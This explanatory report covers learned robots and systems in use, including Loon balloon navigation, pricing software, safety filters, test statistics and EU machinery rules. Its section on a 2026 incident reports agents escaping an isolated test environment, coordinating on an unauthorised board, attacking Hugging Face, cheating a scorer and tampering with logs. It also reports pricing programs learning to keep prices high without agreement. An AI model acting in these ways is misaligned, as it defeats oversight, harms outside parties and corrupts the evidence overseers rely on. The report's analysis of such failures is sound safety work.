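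The difference in training time was much smaller than 2,500 times. The RL-100 robots averaged 10 to 11 hours of their own practice per task, about 30 times as long as ANYmal's whole training. They made about 875 attempts per task, whereas the simulated ANYmals made at least 147,000 in total. The tasks are too different to compare sample efficiency properly, but it makes sense that the real robots made fewer attempts. When attempts take a lot of time and effort, engineers supply more knowledge at the start so that the robot needs fewer of them.

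The number of attempts also affects the chance of an unanticipated solution. By the earlier formula, a solution that turns up once in a million attempts has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing in 875 attempts and about a 14% chance in 147,000. The real robots also started from human demonstrations, and FIND limits how far they can depart from what they already do. Both should keep real robots closer to familiar methods, and Lei and colleagues report improvements mainly in reliability and speed.

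Real hardware can also produce strange solutions when each attempt is short, as Thompson's evolved circuit showed. But a robot arm that takes about 45 seconds per attempt, roughly the pace in both RL-100 and FIND, gives people time to watch. An engineer who checks every hour will miss about 80 of the arm's attempts between checks, whereas ANYmal's simulator could complete the whole of training three times in that hour.

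### What a fleet of robots would change

Robots that run copies of the same policy can share their experience. In the formula for practice time, this raises k, the number of copies practising at once. If the work divided perfectly, ten robots could complete the 85 hours of RL-100 practice in eight and a half hours, and 100 robots in less than an hour.

The need for human help would quickly become a problem in a large fleet. FIND's robot needed someone to step in five times an hour. If each intervention took a minute, 100 such robots would need 500 minutes of help every hour, which is constant work for more than eight people. A fleet therefore needs robots that can recover from most of their own mistakes.

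The learning program also has to keep up with the robots. FIND already pauses its single robot if it gets more than 2,000 steps ahead of the learning, and a hundred robots would produce experience a hundred times as fast. As with OpenAI Five, making batches larger would eventually improve each update very little. Differences between the robots might also slow learning, because a correction that suits a worn gripper may not suit a new one.

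A fleet would help most with rare events. At FIND's pace of 76 attempts an hour, one robot working continuously would meet a one-in-10,000 failure about once every five and a half days. A thousand robots would meet it about every eight minutes, and all of them could benefit after the next update. Robots working in a thousand different kitchens would also encounter variations in light, objects and layout that engineers might never have thought to put in a simulator.

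A fleet is also more likely than a single robot to find a solution nobody anticipated. If a solution turns up once in a million attempts, one robot working at that pace has about a 0.2% chance of finding it in a day without inspection, while a thousand robots have about an 84% chance. If the solution earns a high reward, the next update could spread it to every robot, whether or not people want it. Engineers could reduce this risk by trying each update on a few robots before copying it to the rest, though this would give up some of the speed the fleet had gained.

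## Observations of learned systems in use

Learned systems are worth studying once people rely on them, because their mistakes then have real consequences and they encounter conditions nobody planned for. The evidence is usually messier than in a laboratory, since companies seldom run a comparison group alongside a working product and outsiders rarely see complete records. Loon, a sister company of Google that flew a fleet of balloons, did run a comparison.

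### Balloons over the Pacific

Loon's balloons provided internet access from the stratosphere. They had no engines, so they steered by rising or sinking to a height where the wind blew the right way. A pump made each balloon heavier or lighter by adding or removing air.

*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy for keeping a balloon within 50 kilometres of a chosen point. This is hard because a balloon measures the wind only along its own path, and forecasts for other heights can be wrong.

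The policy trained in a simulator that combined historical winds with random variation. According to *How to Drive a Balloon*, it earned the full reward anywhere within 50 kilometres of the target, and beyond that the reward halved with every additional 100 kilometres. Training took a few weeks and used tens of millions of simulated flight hours (Candido, 2020, *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Even ten million hours is more than 1,100 years. Loon's real balloons had flown about a million hours in total by July 2019.

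That month, Loon tested the policy over Peru. The learned controller flew one balloon, and StationSeeker, which Loon's engineers had written by hand, flew another nearby. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. Because the result from one pair of balloons could be luck, Loon ran a 39-day test over the equatorial Pacific, where StationSeeker already performed very well. The learned controller flew a group of balloons there for nearly 3,000 hours.

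*KEBBABS* (Feri and Gasparotto, 2026), a proposal for a physics experiment using balloons, puts the time within range at 79%. *How to Drive a Balloon* reports that the learned controller stayed on target 7% more often than StationSeeker and used less energy. The gain is between one and two hours a day, whether the 7% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points.

In *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, a commentary on the study, Osprey notes that wind disturbances from higher latitudes reached the tropics during the trial and probably made it easier to stay in place. He warns that the controller might do worse elsewhere. StationSeeker flew in the same experiment, so the unusual winds cast more doubt on the 79% figure than on the comparison between the two controllers. AI Business quotes another comparison from the study, 55.1% against 40.5%, which suggests that the size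 of the advantage depends on the conditions.

### Manoeuvres that Loon's engineers had not planned

Loon's best-documented surprises came from its older navigation software, which did not use reinforcement learning. It worked out efficient routes from wind forecasts and measurements, and its engineers had not specified which manoeuvres it should use. Candido (2019), in *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight*, describes three that he didn't expect:

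- **Zigzags.** People steering the balloons had kept as close as they could to a straight line. The software sometimes almost reversed course to reach a better wind. The first time this happened, the staff took manual control. The first balloon they allowed to finish the manoeuvre set a record time from Puerto Rico to Peru.
- **Waiting.** In late 2017, Candido found four balloons loitering over empty ocean south of Puerto Rico and suspected a configuration error. The forecast showed that the wind was about to change, and the balloons got back to the island sooner by waiting for it.
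- **Figures of eight.** In the first test of holding a position automatically, the balloon flew figures of eight all day. An engineer would probably have programmed a circle.

Software that plans a route from forecasts can also find solutions nobody anticipated, without learning by trial and error, if its designers specify the result they want and leave the method open.

Staff seem to have noticed all three manoeuvres quickly, since the balloons moved slowly and flight engineers watched them around the clock. But it is harder to judge whether unexpected behaviour will work than to notice it. At first the staff saw only a balloon going the wrong way, so they took control and stopped a manoeuvre that would have worked.

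The learned controller's surprises were smaller. Over Peru it zigzagged smoothly through a small local wind pattern, although Candido thought people might expect a learned system to fly more roughly than a hand-designed one. Loon's older software had already zigzagged.

The two controllers differed more over the Pacific. StationSeeker headed for the target, often flew past it and had to turn back, which produced the figures of eight. The learned controller drifted slowly around the target area and saved its power for larger manoeuvres after it left the area. The reward probably explains much of this, because a balloon 45 kilometres from the target earned as much as one directly above it. Candido writes that staying closer gives people a more stable service, but the reward didn't account for this. The designers were still delighted with the result.

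The policy no longer learned when it flew. The ground system ran its fixed network minute by minute, inside a safety layer, to choose the next move. The slow drifting therefore came from simulated practice, and Loon could change it only by installing a new version of the policy, as it did between Peru and the Pacific.

Neither of Candido's accounts describes an accident caused by the learned controller, but both are a company's reports on a project that went well, so they can't replace a safety record. The conditions were also forgiving, because supervisors usually have time to look at a forecast when a balloon turns the wrong way in the stratosphere. Supervisors of a robot arm would not have that time if it swung the wrong way beside a person.

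### Pricing programs that stop competing

Loon's staff could see a strange flight path on a map, but a strange price is harder to recognise because nobody can observe what the price would have been with more competition.

In simulations published in 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and his co-authors let simple reinforcement learning programs set prices for competing sellers, rewarding each program according to its own seller's profit. The programs could see past prices but could not send messages, and nobody told them to cooperate. They consistently settled on prices above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the others responded with low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones.

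An invented example shows how pricing programs can learn to keep prices high. Two petrol stations each earn €100 a day when both charge a high price and €60 when both charge a low one. A station that undercuts its rival earns €150 that day, a gain of €50. If the rival then charges the low price for three days and the first station has to match it, the first station loses €40 a day, or €120 in total. A program that tries undercutting often enough will therefore learn to keep its price high. Two managers who agreed to do this would be breaking the law in most countries, but the programs can learn to do it without an agreement.

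The simulated programs typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years. Pricing software that learned from scratch would therefore have to do most of its practice in a simulator before anyone used it.

The result also depends on how the programs learn. In 2022, the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared programs that learned only from the price they had just charged with programs that also worked out what other prices would have earned. Prices were much closer to the competitive level when the programs considered alternatives. A program that learns only from its own choices can get stuck, like the arm that kept clipping the rim of the bucket because it never tried a hard throw. Some of the high prices in simulations may therefore come from poor exploration rather than a learned strategy of punishing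 price cuts.

### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for an effect of pricing software on real prices. The software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but the researchers could not see the programs or find out which stations had bought them, so they looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly in ways that suggested software, such as more frequent price changes. Most of these abrupt shifts came around the time the software spread, which suggests that the method worked.

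Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't. For instance, a station might buy the software when a nearby competitor is about to close, but it might have raised its prices even without the software. The researchers therefore based their estimates on adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters, which affect many stations at once and should depend less on conditions at any one station.

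In a 2021 draft of their study, Assad and colleagues report that adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competition. A station's margin is the difference between what it charges for fuel and what it pays. In a 2020 draft, they report that in markets with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. On a hypothetical margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add about €1.10 to the price of 50 litres.

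We would expect this pattern if the programs had stopped competing with each other. A station with no competitors has nobody to cooperate with, and one program cannot keep prices high if its rival keeps undercutting it. If the gains had come from better estimates of demand, stations without competitors should have gained too.

But the study cannot show that the programs learned this by trial and error. A fixed rule that matched every price cut within minutes would also make undercutting pointless, through reaction speed rather than learning. Competing stations may instead have bought the same product. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the research, discusses how a shared supplier could act as a hub for coordination between its customers. Someone would have to examine the programs to tell these explanations apart, or to find out whether the software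 was still learning while it set prices.

The first drafts of the study appeared about three years after the software spread, even though drivers could read the prices on every station's sign. No single price would have looked suspicious, so the researchers needed a long record of prices from many stations.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were working as agents, so they could use software and take many steps without a person approving each one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

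OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents spent much of their effort on the test's automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat throughout the test, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept the cheating. METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

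This looks much like reward hacking, because the agents pursued a high score in a way that defeated the purpose of the test. But a test normally measures a model without updating its network, so a reward was probably not shaping the agents' behaviour at the time. If they had a habit of working on the scorer instead of the task, it most likely came from earlier training.

OpenAI's own account partly supports this. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI traced the behaviour back to its research environment, more than two months before the break-in. It called the incident a failure of alignment, meaning the models did not act as their developers intended, as much as a failure of security. The remedies in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* include changes to reinforcement learning, to the models' initial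 training on data and to testing, so they don't establish a single cause. That would take a controlled comparison like the Qwen3-4B experiment, in which researchers trained the same model with and without a loophole.

The attack was fast because large numbers of trained models acted quickly. If all 1,200 agents had run throughout the week of 7 to 13 July, they would have put in a combined 23 years of work. The message board also let them use one another's discoveries, so what one agent found could change what hundreds of others did next, without any further training. The record of play served the same purpose for the reasoning models in the game experiments.

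### Nine days and two months

The delay in detecting the agents' behaviour depends on where the count starts:

| Event | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The behaviour emerges in OpenAI's research environment | May |
| Agents use the message board | 7 to 13 July |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents as the likely source | 20 July |

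OpenAI identified the source of the attack nine days after it began and more than two months after the behaviour first appeared. The attack had ended a week before OpenAI knew whose agents had carried it out. Wiener had warned about this kind of late correction in 1960.

Hugging Face noticed the accidental attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, according to Willison (2026), who reconstructs the events from a talk by OpenAI in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. After an internal investigation, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask it to cancel some login credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI found out only then that its agents were behind the attack.

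The volume of messages would have made human supervision difficult. The agents produced an average of about seven messages and files a minute over the week. Someone who read one every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 24 days to read them all.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI's technical report claims that the automatic safeguards on its public products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. If that is true, the delay came partly from running the agents without those safeguards, and either using them or speeding up human supervision could have shortened it.

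Investigators can rarely read this much of what a system wrote while it was misbehaving, but the record still has gaps. The three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, whereas Redwood Research's online version of the report gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out May, when the behaviour first appeared.

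The agents may also have corrupted the evidence, a possibility that investigators of mechanical failures don't usually have to consider. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs, and according to a summary by the company noze, 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed.

Unlike Loon's Pacific test, the incident had no comparison group. To find out how much speed and communication contributed, researchers would need to run the same agents more slowly, or without messaging, and see whether they still attacked anything.

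## Tests and proofs of limits on learned robot behaviour

Nobody can predict how Ace will play a particular stroke, but its designers can show that the stroke won't drive the racket into the table. To do this, they need a precise description of the harm, a good enough model of the robot, and a way to overrule the policy, but they don't need to understand the policy itself. Other methods try to build the limits into the policy during training, which gives a weaker guarantee.

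### Constrained training

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to make one number large. Constrained training adds a second number, the cost, which counts something the designers want to limit, such as collisions. Training then has to solve this problem:

maximise E[R] while keeping E[C] ≤ d

R is the total reward in an episode, C is the total cost, and d is the limit. E means the average over many episodes.

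In an invented example, a lamp hangs near the bucket. A hard throw earns 10 on average but hits the lamp 2% of the time, while a medium throw earns 5 and never hits it. The engineer sets the limit at one hit per 100 throws. The best policy within that limit throws hard half the time and medium the other half. It earns 7.5 on average and hits the lamp in 1% of throws, the most the limit allows.

A common way to enforce the limit is to subtract a penalty for each hit and adjust the penalty during training. With a penalty of 250, a hard throw is worth 10 − 0.02 × 250 = 5, the same as a medium one. If the penalty is any smaller, the arm does best by always throwing hard, and if it is any larger, the arm does best by always throwing at medium strength. If the program raises the penalty when there are too many hits and lowers it when there are few, the arm may keep switching between hard and medium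 throws without settling on the right mixture.

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports poor results with a simulated cart that balances a pole, and attributes them to swings of this kind. Training with an adjustable penalty gave an average score of 34, with enormous variation between runs, while ordinary training averaged 88.5. In another version of the task, a simpler penalty method reduced the share of steps in which the cart broke its position limit from 35% to 18.3%. A barrier filter, a method explained below, reduced it to zero without lowering the score. The cart was an easy case for the filter because its position is simple to measure and predict.

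Constrained training also relies on the robot meeting the same conditions in use as in training. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, tested a walking policy for the Unitree H1, a humanoid robot. During training, breaking a limit could end the episode, so the policy would get no further reward. The policy still exceeded the limits on motor torque (turning force) 3.14 times a second in simulation and 8.97 times a second on the real robot.

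### Checking that the robot can still stop

A safety layer checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if it would break a limit. The layer has to predict further ahead than the next action. A car travelling at 20 metres a second won't hit a wall 10 metres away in the next tenth of a second, but it can no longer stop in time.

In *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, Kiemel and Kröger (2021) let a robot move only when it has a safe way to stop. Ten times a second, a neural network proposes a short movement. The computer adds a braking path that brings the robot to rest, then simulates both. If neither causes a collision, the robot makes the movement and the computer keeps the braking path in reserve. Otherwise, the robot follows the braking path that the computer checked one step earlier.

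Kiemel and Kröger tested this on a simulated two-armed humanoid that had to touch as many target points as possible in eight seconds:

| Use of the safety layer | Episodes with a collision | Targets reached | Movements replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 64.8% | 18.6 | none |
| Only after training | 0% | 14.9 | 23.0% |
| During and after training | 0% | 16.1 | 9.1% |

The policy lost less performance when it trained with the layer, because it learned to propose fewer movements that the layer would reject. Calculating the reward from the commanded positions instead of the measured ones raised the number of targets to 17.6, still with no collisions. The layer also prevented collisions when an untrained network moved the arms at random. Constrained training can't prevent those collisions, because it discourages violations only after they have occurred.

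The policy could still find its own solutions. When Kiemel and Kröger gave a simulated robot four arms and a single target, it used only two arms and held the others stretched out where they couldn't hit anything.

### How Ace checks a stroke

Ace uses the same method at higher speed. Every 32 milliseconds, its policy chooses a position and speed for each joint to reach 32 milliseconds later. As Dürr and colleagues describe, the control program then does the following:

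1. It calculates a smooth movement to those positions and speeds.
2. It calculates a path from the end of that movement back to rest.
3. It checks whether the robot would hit the table or itself at any point along either.
4. If the check finds no collision, Ace makes the movement. Otherwise, Ace follows the path to rest from the previous round.

All this has to fit into 5 milliseconds. According to the paper's *Supplementary Information*, planning the path to rest takes up to about 1 millisecond and checking for collisions up to about 1.5.

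The proof proceeds one movement at a time. Ace starts at rest, which is safe. Before each movement it already has a checked path back to rest, and it replaces that path only with another checked one. It therefore always has a safe path, however many movements it makes.

The joints must also be able to follow the path to rest. A joint moving quickly near the end of its range may be unable to stop in time, even though its position is still allowed. The control program therefore permits only combinations of position, speed and acceleration from which the joint can stay within its limits indefinitely. Engineers call these combinations an invariant set.

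This argument doesn't depend on how the policy chose the stroke, so an observer can be sure that Ace won't hit the table without predicting where the racket will go, even if the policy is badly trained. The error in simulated air resistance that sent Ace's smashes too far couldn't have made this check fail either, because the check involves only the robot and the table.

It does assume that the program has the correct position for the table, that the calculation finishes on time, and that the arm goes where the program sends it. The last assumption is reasonable because the real arm follows its commands with a delay of less than 5 milliseconds, but small errors still use up some of the safety margin. In Kiemel and Kröger's simulations, the computer rejected any path that came within 1 centimetre of an obstacle. The robots still sometimes came within 2 millimetres, because they didn't follow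 their commands perfectly and the computer checked the paths only 100 times per simulated second.

### Harms that the check leaves out

Ace's check does not include the player. Kiemel and Kröger point out that no robot can guarantee to avoid an obstacle that can move in any way, since a person can walk into a robot that is standing still. Ace's designers instead kept people away from it by telling players to stay on their own side and installing a light curtain that would have triggered an emergency stop if anyone had crossed. Nobody did, so the matches didn't test the curtain. The players also wore goggles, because the check does not prevent the ball from hitting them in the eye.

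The fastest racket speed that Dürr and colleagues measured, 19.8 metres a second, came while Ace was following a path to rest. "Safe" here means only that the robot doesn't hit the table or itself.

The method works for collisions because a computer can calculate the distance between two objects in a fraction of a millisecond, and because a robot arm bolted to the floor is usually safe once it stops. For many other harms, there is no such quick calculation, or stopping is not safe, or both. A humanoid that freezes in mid-stride falls over, and an arm that stops while holding a pan over a flame may start a fire. There is also no formula for calculating whether a household robot will upset its owner by moving an old photograph.

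*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows the value of having a known safe state. In its simulations, a robot car had to stay inside a square wall. A safety layer that looked ahead for a way to stop allowed no violations, because a stopped car can't cross the wall. Another layer, which used a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe, made violations much rarer but came with no formal guarantee.

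Reward hacking is especially hard to prevent with a safety layer. The arm that throws its ball at the outside of the bucket may never collide with anything or exceed a speed limit. The layer could forbid that throw if the engineer knew about it, but the engineer did not anticipate it. To rule out every such trick in advance, the layer would need an exact test for whether the arm was doing what the engineer wanted, and the engineer could have used that test as the reward.

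### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how quickly a machine may approach the edge of its safe set, meaning all the states that the designers allow. The function, usually written h, is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside. For an arm moving towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. The controller must then satisfy this condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −λh

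The constant λ sets how fast the arm may approach the wall from a given distance. If λ is 2 per second, an arm 1 metre from the wall may approach it at up to 2 metres a second. At 10 centimetres the limit is 20 centimetres a second, and at the wall it is zero. Even an arm that always moves at the limit gets closer and closer to the wall without passing through it.

A filter based on this condition sends the policy's command to the motors if the command satisfies the condition. Otherwise, it sends the closest command that does.

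A real arm can't change speed instantly, so Muraccioli and colleagues wrote their conditions in terms of acceleration. To keep a joint below its maximum speed, for example, they required:

acceleration ≤ λ × (maximum speed − current speed)

Limits on position need a longer formula that accounts for both speed and remaining distance, because a fast robot, like a fast car, has to brake earlier.

The guarantee is exact only if the computer predicts the robot's acceleration perfectly. Muraccioli and colleagues calculated that if the prediction can be wrong by up to δ, a joint that starts within its speed limit may exceed it by up to δ/λ. With invented values of 50 degrees per second squared for δ and 10 per second for λ, the joint could exceed its limit by up to 5 degrees per second. An engineer who knows δ can set the limit lower to allow for this, but has to measure the robot to find δ. The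 manufacturer's description of the H1, for example, was wrong about the robot's mass by more than 8 kilograms.

The guarantee also disappears when no command can satisfy all the limits at once. Muraccioli and colleagues saw this only in simulations of uneven ground. They tried slowing the joints or briefly returning control to the policy with its torque capped, but neither gives a formal guarantee.

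Engineers can also use barrier functions during training and then run the robot without the filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports that a real Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. This method avoids the problem of a filter correcting a policy that was trained without it. But nothing checks the robot's actions as it runs, so the engineers again depend on training conditions resembling real ones.

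### Results on real robots

Muraccioli and colleagues tested their filter on two real robots. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of filter on a 16-joint robot hand that had to turn and shift objects in its grip without dropping them.

| Robot and violation | Policy alone | With filter | Effect on performance |
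|---|---|---|---|
| Kinova arm: exceeding a joint limit from an unfamiliar starting position | Yes, causing a shutdown | No | In normal use, path changed by less than 0.5 mm |
| H1 humanoid: exceeding any limit | 10.04 times a second | 0.80 or 1.32 times a second | Measured only in simulation |
| Robot hand: dropping an object | 16 drops | 4 drops | Goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5% |

The two figures for the filtered H1 come from two versions of the filter. Both eliminated the torque violations, which made up most of the total, leaving only joint-speed violations. One version raised joint-speed violations from 1.05 to 1.32 a second. Neither version allowed any violations in simulation, which suggests that errors in the model of the robot caused the remaining ones. Each test lasted only about a minute.

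In simulations of fast walking, the filter kept the H1 within its specified limits but did not prevent falls, which those limits did not cover. Muraccioli and colleagues ended each trial when the robot fell or broke a limit. The unfiltered policy lasted a median of 2.6 seconds, and its trials usually ended because it broke a joint limit. With the filter, it lasted about 3 seconds and every trial ended in a fall. When the researchers let the unfiltered policy continue after breaking limits, it stayed up for about as long as the filtered one.

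Chuang and colleagues point out that a valid barrier function is hard to construct for a complex system, and that existing barrier filters for grasping and handling objects rely on simplified models. One alternative is to calculate the safety of every state on a grid, but 16 joints with ten positions each would give 10¹⁶ combinations, before counting speeds. Chuang and colleagues instead trained a second network to correct the policy's actions. This does not guarantee safety, but engineers can adjust how strongly the network intervenes.

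The hand attempted 4,800 goals in total. If Chuang and colleagues divided these equally between their four set-ups, each set-up had 1,200, and the filter prevented 12 drops but the hand reached about 44 fewer goals. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how easily the object breaks. Drops are harder to prevent when the sensors give a poorer view of the object, and the filter reduced them only from 88 to 46 when the policy had to rely on a wrist camera instead of precise motion tracking.

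Moving obstacles are also harder. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports that a filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%, with no significant change in how often the robot completed its task. That is a large improvement, but a robot that hits something in more than a quarter of its attempts is still too dangerous to work beside.

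A learned safety filter can make a robot less safe. In *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026), the original policy stayed safe in 57.8% of attempts at one task. A filter trained beforehand lowered that to 18.2%, while one that adapted to the policy and its surroundings raised it to 80.2%. Engineers should therefore test a learned filter together with the policy it will correct, and test it again if either changes.

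Better training can recover performance lost to a safety filter. *SAGE* (2026) reports that, in the Isaac Lab simulator, a barrier filter cut collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand steps but lowered the robots' success rate from 67.3% to 59.3%. With the same filter, an improved training method raised the success rate to 71% and cut collisions to 0.5 per thousand steps.

### What a run of successes proves

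Without a proof, engineers have to rely on tests. If a robot fails at a rate p and its attempts are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, and it is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with such a run. For small p, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

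| Attempts without a failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

RL-100's robots succeeded in all 1,000 of their trials, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3%. At 80 attempts an hour, day and night, that rate would mean nearly six failures a day. The trials covered eight different tasks, so the 0.3% figure applies to that mixture. Taken alone, the 250 towel folds by one version of the policy are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1.2%.

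Dürr and colleagues ran a serve at least 20 times on the real robot to check that it met their 5% limit on failures. But 20 perfect serves rule out only failure rates above about 14%, and it would take about 60 to rule out rates above 5%. This hardly matters for a serve, because a bad one only loses a point, but it would matter a great deal for a robot that lifts patients out of bed.

Testing for very rare failures soon becomes impractical. Three million attempts at 45 seconds each would take one robot more than four years. A simulator could run them much faster, but the bound on the failure rate would then apply only to the simulated robot.

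The bound also applies only if the robot's future tasks resemble the tests. RL-100's pouring robot succeeded every time in the main trials but only 60% of the time with a differently shaped container. A person looking for a weakness, like the researchers who beat KataGo, will choose tasks as unlike the tests as possible. The count of successes also applies to only one version of the policy, so if engineers retrain the robot after its 1,000th success, the count restarts at zero.

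One advantage of tests over proofs is that someone watching 1,000 attempts may notice a problem nobody had thought of, whereas a proof covers only the harms the designers wrote down.

### Time for a person to step in

Human supervision can make up for some of these gaps, but only if the supervisor is quick enough. A person can prevent an accident when:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the machine to stop < time until the harm

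Elite table tennis players take about 232 milliseconds to react to what they see. At its top measured speed, Ace's racket would cover 4.6 metres in that time, which is more than the width of its working area. A supervisor with a finger on the stop button could end the match after a dangerous stroke but couldn't prevent the stroke. By contrast, an arm limited to 25 centimetres a second would move only 25 centimetres even if the supervisor took a full second to react.

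Noticing a problem and deciding what to do often takes much longer than a person's reaction time. Loon's staff had plenty of time to study their balloons' strange manoeuvres and still stopped one that would have worked. A supervisor who has watched a robot succeed 1,000 times is also likely to be paying less attention when it fails.

When a robot moves too fast for anyone to react, people can still make the important decisions beforehand, such as limiting its speed and force. These limits work whatever the policy does. Halving an arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, so a collision does less damage, and gives a supervisor twice as long to react. Such limits suit a robot that folds towels, but they would make Ace useless, so its designers relied on distance and goggles to protect people.

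Engineers can also release a robot in stages. Ace began by juggling a ball, moved on to friendly rallies, and then played stronger and stronger opponents. Michael Spranger told Sony AI that the first people to face it wore helmets, pads and glasses, and that the team removed some of this equipment only after validation and safety certification. Each stage limits the harm from a mistake that the previous stage didn't reveal. Staged release works only if the team is willing to stop when something goes wrong.

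Freezing the policy after testing keeps the test results relevant but prevents further improvement, so most teams will eventually want to retrain it. Requiring someone to approve each new version gives engineers a chance to repeat their tests first.

How many tests and proofs engineers have to repeat depends on what has changed. Between Ace's 2025 and 2026 matches, Sony AI replaced its collection of policies with one larger network. The argument for Ace's collision check doesn't depend on the network, so it would also cover the new policy. But the robot also has new motors and lighter parts, which affect how the arm moves and stops, so the engineers would need to confirm that the model behind the check still matched the robot. The earlier match results would be of little use for estimating how often the new policy missed the ball.

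### What EU law will require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) contains rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which broadly means behaviour that can change through learning. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. The original text gave the date as 14 January, which the EU later corrected.

For machines of this kind that are designed to work with some autonomy, the regulation makes several demands:

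- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include dangers that it can foresee from the way the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve after sale.
- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Software that performs a safety function must allow the recording of data about its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

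The regulation also forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules that could create a hazard, including during learning, whether the machine or its operator makes them.

These rules fit the methods described above fairly well. A manufacturer can't list every movement a learning robot might make, but it can define a space and use a safety layer to keep the robot inside it. The rules help less with harm within the permitted space and task, such as a robot handing someone scalding tea.

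The strictest procedure applies when machine learning performs the safety function itself and its behaviour can evolve. An independent body must assess such a system, because the manufacturer isn't allowed to certify it alone. The rule would probably cover a learned filter that kept adapting while it protected people from a robot arm, but not a fixed, hand-written collision check, even if the policy being checked had learned everything by trial and error. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is less clear how the rule treats a learned filter that no longer changes.

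Retraining a robot can also bring new legal duties. The regulation treats anyone who changes a machine after sale as its manufacturer if the original manufacturer didn't plan the change and it creates a new hazard or a greater risk that calls for significant new protective measures. That person must then have the affected machine assessed again. The rule covers software as well as hardware, so it could apply to a factory that retrains its own robot. It doesn't require official approval for every update, and it normally wouldn't cover an update that the manufacturer had planned and included in its risk assessment.
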